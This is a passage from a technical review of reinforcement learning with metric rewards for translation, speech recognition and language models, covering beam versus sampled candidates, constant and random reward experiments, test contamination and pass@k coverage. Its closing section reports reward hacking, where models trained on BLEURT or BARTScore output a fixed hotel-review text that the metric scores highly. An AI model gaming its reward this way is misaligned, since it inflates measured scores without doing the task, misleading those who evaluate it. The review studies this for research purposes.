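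Wu and colleagues found the opposite when they trained Transformers with REINFORCE on three translation tasks. Each BLEU score below is an average over at least five runs.

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE, beam search | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| REINFORCE, sampling | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |

Sampling beat beam search by only 0.16 to 0.28 BLEU points, but this was most of the total gain over likelihood training, because training on beam candidates barely helped. Wu and colleagues think sampling helped by showing the model more varied translations. Sampling still beat beam search when they rewarded each token by how much it raised the BLEU score of the partial translation.

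Mixing in 30% likelihood loss mattered about as much, adding another 0.16 to 0.32 points. A learned baseline changed the scores by at most 0.04. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that sampling noise is small in translation, because the model concentrates its probability on a few sentences.

They also used beam search and sampling together to train on Chinese sentences that had no human translation. They took the model's beam-search output as the reference and scored sampled translations against it. They combined this data with English sentences that a second model had translated into Chinese. With the extra data, likelihood training reached 26.13 on Chinese–English, and reinforcement learning raised this to 26.73. The gain of 0.60 is close to the 0.75 they got on the original data, even though the starting model was 1.84 points better. Gains from metric training therefore don't always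 shrink much as the starting model improves.

### Word error rate in speech recognition

Shannon trained speech recognisers on word errors, using 100 sampled transcripts per recording. The standard method at the time minimised the expected number of frames (short slices of audio) assigned to the wrong speech sound. Compared with that method, training on word errors lowered the word error rate on Google Home queries from 6.6% to 6.2% and gave relative improvements of 3–6% on voice search. Shannon's update has the same form as RLOO.

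Shannon's lattices contain only some of the possible transcripts, so the method combines search with sampling. The experiments didn't include a version trained on a list of the best transcripts.

Prabhavalkar and colleagues compared beam search and sampling on a speech recogniser that outputs transcripts letter by letter, using about 12,500 hours of voice searches. Training on samples halved the expected number of word errors on held-out recordings, and using more samples reduced it further. But the word error rate of the top beam-search transcript, the one a user would see, got worse. Training on the beam-search list lowered that rate by about 10.4%, and a list of four transcripts did about as well as longer lists. On a separate test set, the rate fell from 8.1% to 7.5%. For a second model, which processes the recording in both directions, it fell from 7.2% to 6.9%.

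A small example shows how the average can improve without improving the top transcript. Suppose a model gives transcript A, which has one error, probability 0.4, and gives the correct transcript B probability 0.2. The other 0.4 belongs to unlikely transcripts with five errors on average. The expected number of errors is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.4. The coefficients in the two gradients are:

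| | Full gradient | List of A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean errors | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| Coefficient of A | 0.4 × (1 − 2.4) = −0.56 | 0.67 × (1 − 0.67) = +0.22 |
| Coefficient of B | 0.2 × (0 − 2.4) = −0.48 | 0.33 × (0 − 0.67) = −0.22 |
| Ratio of A to B after one step | 2.17 | 1.28 |

A negative coefficient raises an output's score. A and B are both much better than the average over all transcripts, so the full gradient raises both, and it raises A more because A is more likely. If each transcript has its own adjustable score, a step of size 1 increases the ratio of A's probability to B's from 2 to 2.17. Expected errors fall because the unlikely transcripts lose probability, but beam search still returns A. On the two-item list, A is worse than the list's average, so the same step moves the model towards B. The full gradient would eventually favour B too, once the unlikely transcripts had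 lost enough probability, so the example explains slow progress on the top transcript better than it explains the deterioration that Prabhavalkar and colleagues saw.

They attributed the result to a mismatch between sampling and decoding, because beam search follows the most likely tokens at each step, whereas sampling also explores less likely paths that the finished system will never take. They noted that Sak and colleagues had successfully trained a different kind of recogniser on samples. A follow-up from the same group, *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017), used the beam-search list but cited this comparison, so it doesn't count as a second test.

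### Speech recognisers built on language models

Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, repeated the comparison with GRPO at Amazon. In their recognisers, a language model with 2 or 8 billion weights writes the transcript from the output of a speech encoder. Beam-search candidates often worked better on noisy recordings, and sampled candidates worked better on cleaner ones. Groups of 6 and 10 candidates gave similar results. They didn't publish the scores for either comparison, so the size of these effects is unknown.

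They published word error rates before and after GRPO, which used the negative word error rate as the reward. The last three test sets come from sources not in the training data.

| Test recordings | 2B before | 2B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Speech (noisy) | 23.5 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Multilingual Librispeech | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Voxpopuli | 10.1 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
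| TED talks | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 56.0 | 20.0 | 100.3 | 22.2 |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 87.9 | 37.6 | 228.0 | 39.7 |

GRPO produced little or no gain on familiar, clean speech and very large gains on meetings. Word error rate counts inserted words, so it can exceed 100%. On meetings recorded with a distant microphone, GRPO cut the larger model's insertions from 195% of the number of words spoken to 9%. The GRPO training data included no meeting recordings, so the training seems to have taught the model to stop inventing text when the audio is unclear.

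Shivakumar and colleagues also trained the 2B model on the meetings themselves. GRPO reached 15.6% on headset recordings and 32.0% on distant-microphone recordings, compared with 19.2% and 44.3% for likelihood training. They claim that GRPO without meeting data also beat likelihood training on meetings. Their figures support this for the distant microphone (37.6% against 44.3%) but not for the headsets (20.0% against 19.2%).

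Two experiments from 2026 help separate the effect of the reward from that of extra training. In *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), one pass of GRPO over 15,285 clips lowered the word error rate by a relative 1.8% and the character error rate by a relative 5.8%. One more pass of likelihood training over the same clips raised both error rates. GRPO lowered the character error rate more than the word error rate partly because the model replaced fragments and unrelated words with near-miss spellings, which still count as word errors.

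The difference was far larger in *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026), which adapted a recogniser to banking calls using only computer-generated speech. The word error rate was 36.7% with likelihood training, 22.1% with GRPO, and 20.2% with likelihood training followed by GRPO. On real recordings, GRPO lowered the rate only from 10.3% to 9.5%. As with the AMI meetings, the likelihood-trained model inserted confident text where the audio provided little information.

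### Possible explanations for the conflict

Four of these studies compared the two kinds of candidates directly.

| Study | Task | Update | Better candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edunov and colleagues | Translation | Renormalised risk with likelihood loss | Beam search |
| Wu and colleagues | Translation | REINFORCE, no baseline | Sampling |
| Prabhavalkar and colleagues | Speech recognition | Word errors minus their mean, with likelihood loss | Beam search |
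| Shivakumar and colleagues | Speech recognition | GRPO | Beam search on noisy audio, sampling on clean audio |

Set size could matter because a few random samples often miss good outputs that beam search would find. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives some support for this in experiments that adapt speech recognisers to new accents and recording conditions without reference transcripts. Beam-search transcripts generally worked better than random samples, particularly in sets of 4 and 16. But Edunov and colleagues found beam search better at all their set sizes, while Wu and colleagues found sampling better using a formula with just one translation per sentence. Set size can therefore explain part of beam search's advantage, but not why these two studies disagree.

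Decoding doesn't explain the disagreement either. Wu and colleagues used beam search of width 6 to produce their test translations, so their experiment had the mismatch that Prabhavalkar and colleagues described, and sampling still did better. The argument for matching training to decoding is stronger when users see a list of beam-search results rather than a single output. *LocalSUG* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries for local services by showing the top few results of a beam search. Its developers train it with GRPO on beam-search groups, and the reward penalises candidates ranked too low to be shown, so training improves the ranking.

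The strength of the starting model fits the results somewhat better. A weak model, or a good one on noisy audio, puts a lot of probability on poor outputs, so random samples include many of them, while beam search filters them out. On clean audio, beam search's top outputs may be nearly identical, so their scores hardly differ and the update is weak, whereas sampling still finds alternatives. This account matches the split that Shivakumar and colleagues reported, and Wu and colleagues' preference for sampling with strong Transformers. But beam search also did better with the voice-search models, whose error rates were only 7–8%, similar to those on some of Shivakumar and colleagues' cleaner test sets. No study varied the strength of the model while keeping everything else fixed.

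The studies also differ in their update rules, which may matter more. Without a baseline, REINFORCE raises the probability of any candidate with a positive BLEU score. If the candidate comes from beam search, the update mostly raises the probability of a translation that was already likely. The renormalised risk has a built-in baseline, so it can use small differences between similar outputs. This would explain why beam candidates helped Edunov and colleagues but did almost nothing for Wu and colleagues. Training the same model with each combination of update rule and candidate type would test this explanation.

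### Fresh and fixed candidates

A developer also has to decide how often to generate candidates. Edunov and colleagues compared generating all the candidate sets once before training with generating a new set each time a sentence appeared in training.

| Candidates | BLEU | Gain over likelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training with label smoothing) | 32.21 | |
| Fixed | 32.44 | 0.23 |
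| Fresh | 32.85 | 0.64 |

Fixed candidates gave about a third of the gain, but training ran 26 times as fast. That could be a worthwhile tradeoff when compute is limited, although the experiment didn't compare the two versions after the same amount of computation. Edunov and colleagues suggested that future work could compromise by regenerating the candidates every few batches or by mixing old candidates with new ones. Language-model developers now do something similar when they make several updates on one batch of samples and use clipping to limit how far the model moves from the one that generated them.

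### The reference and other outside solutions

Shen and colleagues included the reference in every candidate set, and their training worked well, though they didn't test it without the reference. Adding the reference to the candidates destabilised Edunov and colleagues' training.

Set size may account for the difference. Suppose the model's own translations have BLEU scores between 0.25 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.30, and the reference scores 1.0. With nearly equal weights, adding the reference changes the mean as follows:

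| Model's own candidates | Mean without the reference | Mean with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

With 5 candidates, even the model's best translation is below the new mean, so the update lowers the probability of every translation the model produced. With 100, the better translations remain above the mean, and the update still raises their probability. Shen and colleagues drew 100 samples, while Edunov and colleagues used 5 or 16 candidates from beam search. Beam search candidates tend to have similar scores, which makes it more likely that all of them fall below the mean.

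Recent work on language models has revived the idea for problems that the model can't yet solve. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such methods. LUFFY adds solutions from stronger models to the group before computing the advantages, and adjusts their weights to keep the model from imitating them superficially and losing variety in its own outputs. CHORD keeps expert solutions out of the group and trains on them with a separate likelihood loss, whose weight changes during training. In translation terms, LUFFY uses the reference as a candidate, while CHORD uses it through the likelihood loss.

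ARPO, which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, adds a stored success from earlier in training to a group of attempts only when every attempt has failed, so it doesn't distort groups in which the model sometimes succeeds. A group of eight failures gives no gradient, but with seven failures and one stored success, GRPO gives the success an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38.

### Why language-model training settled on sampling

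Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning of language models as almost entirely on-policy. One reason is that generating new answers takes fairly little compute, so there is less need to reuse old data. Fresh samples also avoid the need to correct for outputs from a different distribution, and that correction can make training unstable.

*QuasiMoTTo* (2026) points out that using beam search outputs in reinforcement learning would introduce substantial bias, because they don't correspond to draws from any well-defined distribution. Stochastic beam search, a randomised version, samples without replacement, but the weights needed for an unbiased estimate can have high variance.

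Beam search is also poorly suited to long answers with 0/1 rewards, because two long solutions to a maths problem that differ by one word usually reach the same final answer and earn the same reward. If every solution in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. By contrast, a model can still learn which wording is better from a list of similar translations, because translations that differ by one word usually have different BLEU scores. Developers also usually run language models by sampling, so Prabhavalkar and colleagues' reason for training on beam outputs doesn't apply.

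### Tree and beam search in recent training

Some developers have reintroduced search in forms that keep more variety. Yang and colleagues describe three methods that branch at tokens where the model is uncertain, instead of writing every solution from the start. TreePO reuses stored computation for the text that branches share, which cuts the compute needed for generation by up to 43%. TreeRL uses the tree to score intermediate steps without a separate reward model. BFS-PO starts new branches from the shortest correct solution found so far, to encourage concise reasoning. Branching also helps identify which choices affected the reward, since two solutions with the same opening can differ in reward only because of what follows.

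Search may be even more useful for agents, because one bad action can ruin a whole attempt. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner can't be recovered. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights on Sokoban, a game of crossing a frozen lake, and a simulated online shop. Its version of beam search keeps two partial attempts, tries four actions across them at each turn, and keeps the best two results. It ranks results by the state of the game or progress on the task, whereas ordinary beam search ranks partial outputs by the probability the model assigns them.

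This takes about twice as many actions as ordinary sampling. Djuhera and colleagues found that success rates rose by up to 15 percentage points across the search methods they tried, and that the agents needed no search after training. They attribute the gains to the structure of the search and not just to the extra computation.

The selected attempts no longer represent the agent's normal behaviour. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, the best of four independent attempts succeeds 34% of the time. The agent then has more successes to learn from, but the group's average reward overstates how well it does without search. Djuhera and colleagues leave the update rule unchanged and argue that moderate search stays close to the current policy, because the model itself proposes every action.

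*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) combined beam search and sampled candidates in one group. The models were versions of Llama with 1 to 8 billion weights, and the program blocked any token that would break a fixed output format. For each input, the group contained several sampled outputs and the top result of a beam search. RLOO compared them all on the same reward, so the beam output gained probability only if it scored above the others. A frozen copy of the original model computed the reward without a reference, based on how probable the output was given the input and how well the frozen model could reconstruct the input from the output.

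After training, the models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained models when both used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely permitted token at each step. On two of the three tasks, the trained models with greedy decoding matched or beat the untrained models using beam search. The estimate would be biased even without the beam candidate, because the program samples from the restricted distribution but computes the update with the model's unrestricted probabilities.

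## Experiments that replace the reward with a constant or random one

A model may improve after reinforcement learning because of the information in the reward or because training changes it in ways unrelated to what the reward measures. To separate the two effects, researchers repeat the training with a reward that carries no information, either giving every output the same score or scoring each one at random. If the model improves just as much, the information in the original reward did not cause the improvement.

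Replacing the reward with a constant or random one shows whether the reward's content mattered for one model on one test. Two claims that often appear alongside such experiments need different evidence. One is that reinforcement learning only makes existing answers likelier, and the other is that it can't find answers the model never samples. Either could be true even if the reward's content matters a great deal, because the reward may determine which existing answers become likelier.

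### A constant reward in translation

Choshen and colleagues further trained a German–English Transformer with REINFORCE. Its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with BLEU as the reward, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1.

In theory, a constant reward should do nothing, because the updates average to zero even though each one is nonzero. With a reward of 1, each REINFORCE update raises the log-probability of whatever the model just sampled, which amounts to likelihood training on the model's own output.

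Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2, each token has its own adjustable score, and the step size is 0.1. Drawing A raises A's probability to 0.806, and drawing B lowers it to 0.773. The model draws A four times as often, so the changes cancel on average. But in translation training, the same sentence and prefix rarely occur more than a few times. Three draws have about a 51% chance of all being A, so the usual result is a small gain for the token that was already more likely.

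Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. They measured it partly by entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. In a simulation, one update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In the translation model, training with the BLEU reward lowered it from 3.45 to 2.82.

Peakiness can't fully explain the higher score. If training sharpened every distribution by the same exponent, the most likely token at each step would stay the same, so greedy decoding would produce the same text. The gain must come from uneven changes to the distributions or from the way beam search compares longer outputs. With either reward, the trained model ranked the reference's token first more often and second less often. A constant reward contains no information about the reference, so this shift must come from what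 the model had already learned.

### Correct words that start low in the ranking

Choshen and colleagues also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from a trained Transformer's probabilities. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the other tokens among the ten most likely, and 0 for the rest. The correct token became the most likely within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates.

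Progress is this slow because the average update to a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability. If two tokens' rewards exceed the mean by the same amount, the score of a token with probability 0.01 rises fifty times more slowly than that of a token with probability 0.5. Minimum-risk training with 20 samples and an alpha of 0.005 gave similar results, although it made the distribution only slightly peakier.

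This would be a serious limit for translation. The Transformer already ranked the reference's token first in about two thirds of cases, but in about half of the others it ranked the token fourth or lower. The simulation may overstate the difficulty, however, because it gave each token its own score. A real network uses the same weights in every context, so what it learns from one sentence can raise the probability of the right word in another.

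### The same test in a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the constant-reward test on the German–English model they adapted to talks, and on a second model that had already been trained on those talks. The table gives BLEU with a beam width of 5. The last column shows how much the average probability of the most likely token rose in the new domain, relative to its starting value.

| Further training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top probability, new domain |
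|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum-risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| Likelihood training on reference translations | | 29.38 | 25% |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the model peakier than any other method did, without improving its translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that scores fell during this training, so the 20.35 in the table is apparently the score of the unchanged starting model. A learning rate ten times lower gave an average gain of only 0.09. Likelihood training on references produced the best translations and the smallest rise in peakiness. For this model, the content of the reward mattered, and peakiness was a poor indicator of translation quality.

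The studies disagree partly because Choshen and colleagues continued training on the kind of data their model had already learned from, where there was little left to gain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's best result on familiar data was also only 0.56 points above the starting model. When the real reward adds less than half a point, it is hard to distinguish from a constant one in an experiment.

The baseline matters too. If sampled translations have an average BLEU of 0.30 and typically differ from that by 0.05, most of each REINFORCE update without a baseline comes from the constant 0.30 rather than from differences in quality. In the new domain, subtracting the average added nearly two BLEU points. But Choshen and colleagues found that their model did not learn at all when they subtracted a baseline that made the expected reward zero. They took this as evidence that its earlier gains had not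 come from the reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied exploration, meaning how widely the model samples beyond its most likely outputs. In the new domain, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 reached 23.82, compared with 21.58 at 1.2, probably because a model poorly adapted to the domain produces many bad translations when it samples more widely. On familiar data, higher temperatures moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, which is some evidence against the pessimistic simulation. The constant reward added 0.41 points on familiar data in the earlier study but 0.01 in the later one, a discrepancy that remains unexplained.

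### Random and wrong rewards for maths

A constant reward has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean leaves every advantage at zero. For language models, researchers therefore use random rewards, which still differ within a group. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems.

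| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The commonest of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gave nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Reward probabilities from 0.1% to 70% all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero changed nothing. The gains can't be explained by most of the randomly rewarded answers being correct, because most of the randomly penalised answers would then have been correct too.

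The wrong answers still carried some information. They were the model's own most common mistakes, so the reasoning that led to them was often largely right, and a response had to present a readable answer to earn the reward.

The result did not carry over to most other models. Shao and colleagues trained ten models, and the Llama and OLMo models generally stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions date from after the models' training. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the 2024 competition, the coin-toss reward had added 10.2 points and correct rewards had added 15.3. These results contradict the general claim that the reward is irrelevant, but they show that a large gain on one popular combination of model and test is weak evidence that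 a reward works.

### What the model already knew how to do

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If every answer had used code at the original 60.9% accuracy, the overall score would have risen by 11.5 points, a little over half of the gain from random rewards.

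Prompting alone can bring out the same habit. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would solve the problem in Python, its score rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, because that model was bad at this kind of reasoning. Code isn't the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 as much as before when only wrong answers without Python earned the reward.

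A prompt that adds 15 points also raises doubts about the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a good prompt, which requires no further training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the untrained model had reached without the template.

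### Contaminated test sets

Wu, Zhang and colleagues propose that the model had seen the test problems before. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. If they are right, almost any training could prompt the model to recall memorised answers.

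They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewards that penalised accuracy made performance collapse.

The completion test is strong evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because long calculations also need different reasoning from competition problems. A useful habit like writing code may therefore help less with them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and links the gains to memorisation in particular layers of the network. But it classes questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes the disputed claim that the gains come from leaked answers.

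### Clipping

Random rewards are as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so the direction of training must come from something else. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which cuts off an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value.

With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase. The lower limit is 0.68. If other updates push the token below that, clipping cancels further decreases but still allows increases, so the net push is upward. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both of which it can reach, so it gets no such advantage. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write. In the original experiments,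 random rewards without clipping gave no dependable gain over 650 updates, although individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same model and similar settings but a different prompt. Random rewards often helped when clipping was off, and the score could decline when it was on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the clipping correction was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update, and concluded that it could not provide a useful signal. This comparison is less decisive than it looks because, with random rewards, the rest of the update averages out to zero over many responses, while even a small bias accumulates.

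Random rewards lowered the model's entropy with clipping and raised it without clipping. Accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy alone doesn't explain the gains. This agrees with the translation results, in which the constant reward made the model's output distribution peakier without improving its translations.

### Stronger models and narrower prompts

Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. They used random rewards to train a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, before the gradients exploded and the score collapsed. The score also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen models. Contamination could still explain it, because Chen and colleagues say that both models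 behind the distilled Llama were contaminated on MATH-500.

Their theory explains less than their experiments do. They calculate how much of the signal favouring correct answers is lost when the rewards are random. With 16 answers, the expected loss is 12 × 4/16 = 3 when 12 are correct and 4 when 8 are correct, but it is also 3 when only 4 are correct. Random rewards give correct answers an average advantage of zero in every case, so the formula can't explain why strong models would improve and weak ones would not.

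*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards. On one set of answers, the first checkpoint gained 0.6 points and the second 4.5. On another set, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The gain therefore depends on both the checkpoint and the answers used to train it. OLMo-2 was one of the model families that barely responded to random rewards in the earlier study. Training on prompts made of random tokens, which contain no task, produced little improvement.

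The effect of random rewards may also depend on the range of prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards can help on a narrow set of prompts if the model already gives the correct answers high probability. On a broad set, random rewards raised entropy and damaged the model's abilities. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

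### Whether training only sharpens

Shao and colleagues saw their results as support for the broader idea that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They counted Choshen and colleagues' paper among the earlier evidence for it. Testing this idea requires a measurement other than the average score, which can rise either because the model gains new abilities or because it makes better use of old ones.

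*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two questions 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is close to 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one question and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second question.

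They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on those problems and on 821 others.

| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

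Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 updates, with little loss of coverage. The next 300 updates added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones. Pass@256 on new problems fell by another 4.4 points, so longer training in this experiment narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

Some of Yue and colleagues' results don't support their claim that untrained models consistently overtake trained ones as k increases. When they compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on MATH-500, every trained model had a slightly higher pass@256 than the untrained one, at 96.4–97.4% against 96.2%. On the new Omni-MATH problems, three of the six were also slightly ahead. Scores near 100% are a poor test of coverage, but these results fit little change better than a consistent loss.

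Individual questions show the same pattern. With many attempts, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. A trained version solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. In a listed range of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not solved, while the starting model solved 23. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the untrained models' successes. Yue and colleagues found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest questions that the untrained model solved in an easier maths benchmark.

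Loss of entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the untrained model's. Its pass@k at large k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. By contrast, a model trained by likelihood on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its starting model at every k. Those solutions contained reasoning that the smaller model would rarely have written itself.

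Some evidence points in the other direction. On the new arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the best it had reached in 16 attempts before training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model combining reliable single steps into longer calculations. But 16 attempts is far fewer than 256, so this doesn't show that the model could never have produced such solutions before training.

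### Answers the model never samples

For a single question considered alone, the claim that training can't find what it never samples is almost true by definition, because a group of answers that all score 0 produces no update. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, with 128 prompts in a batch and 8 answers to each, 450 updates draw about 230 answers to each of the 2,000 training questions. If the model's chance of a correct answer is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one during training is about 2%. The pass@256 test uses a similar number of attempts, so a question that the untrained model failed in all 256 would probably have given little or no direct signal in training either. A correct answer may still have a nonzero probability, but the model would need far more samples to find it.

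The argument is weaker for a model that learns from many questions at once, because practice on easier questions can make a correct answer to a hard one more likely. It also depends on a reward that is zero for everything except a complete success. Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with their arithmetic questions, whose answers often had many decimal places. The model almost never matched them exactly, and training with a 0/1 reward was unstable. They replaced it with a reward that falls gradually with the error:

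r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (a tiny constant in the last denominator prevents division by zero). If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,590 earns about 0.5 and an answer of 8,586.5 earns about 0.75. Like the partial credit that Lyu and Ke gave for nearly correct molecules, this lets the model improve before it has ever sampled an exact answer.

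*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tested this limit by changing which behaviours the starting model was likely to produce. With a correct reward that gave enough intermediate feedback, reinforcement learning taught behaviours that had almost no probability at the start. The paper attributes the apparent ceiling in earlier work to sparse rewards.

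## Experiments that optimise a flawed metric

Training a model on a metric also reinforces the metric's mistakes. If the metric gives a bad translation a high score, each update that has this translation among its candidates makes it more likely. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up but the model does its task no better.

To check whether a model is exploiting flaws in its training metric, researchers track several other metrics not used in training and read the outputs when the scores diverge. They need to read the outputs because a fall in the other metrics doesn't prove that the training metric is flawed. BLEU, for example, also falls when a translation model switches to good paraphrases.

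### Training on six translation metrics

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested six metrics in this way:

- BLEU.
- BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of the vectors that a language model computes for them.
- BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model called BART gives to a text.
- BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, which are learned metrics trained on human ratings. UniTE came in two versions, one of which also reads the source sentence.

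They trained Transformers by likelihood in six translation directions, between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then continued with minimum-risk training on one metric at a time, using 12 beam-search candidates per sentence, and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the training metric. The table gives relative changes for English–German. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

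| Training metric | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | +3% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +22% | −39% | −4% |

In one translation direction, training on BLEU never raised the score above the starting model's 28.4, and in the other five it added at most 1%. Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to choose the starting checkpoint. They also took their candidates from beam search, which had barely helped Wu and colleagues' Transformers either.

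Training on COMET or UniTE lowered BLEU in every translation direction. Yan and colleagues think the models moved towards translations with the right meaning but different words, and they consider these metrics more robust than the others. Their explanation is plausible for COMET, but training on the version of UniTE that reads the source cut BLEU from 28.4 to about 17 and also lowered BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT and COMET. Without human ratings, a milder flaw in UniTE is hard to rule out.

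### One hotel review for hundreds of inputs

The outputs of the models trained with BLEURT and BARTScore clearly show that these metrics are flawed. The BLEURT-trained model gave the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The text praises a hotel's location and staff, repeats the praise in slightly different words, and includes a word that doesn't exist in German. For another 386 sentences, the output differed from this text only in the capitalisation of one letter, so the two versions made up 36% of all outputs.

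BLEURT gives this text a high score whatever the reference is. The text scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing someone sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation.

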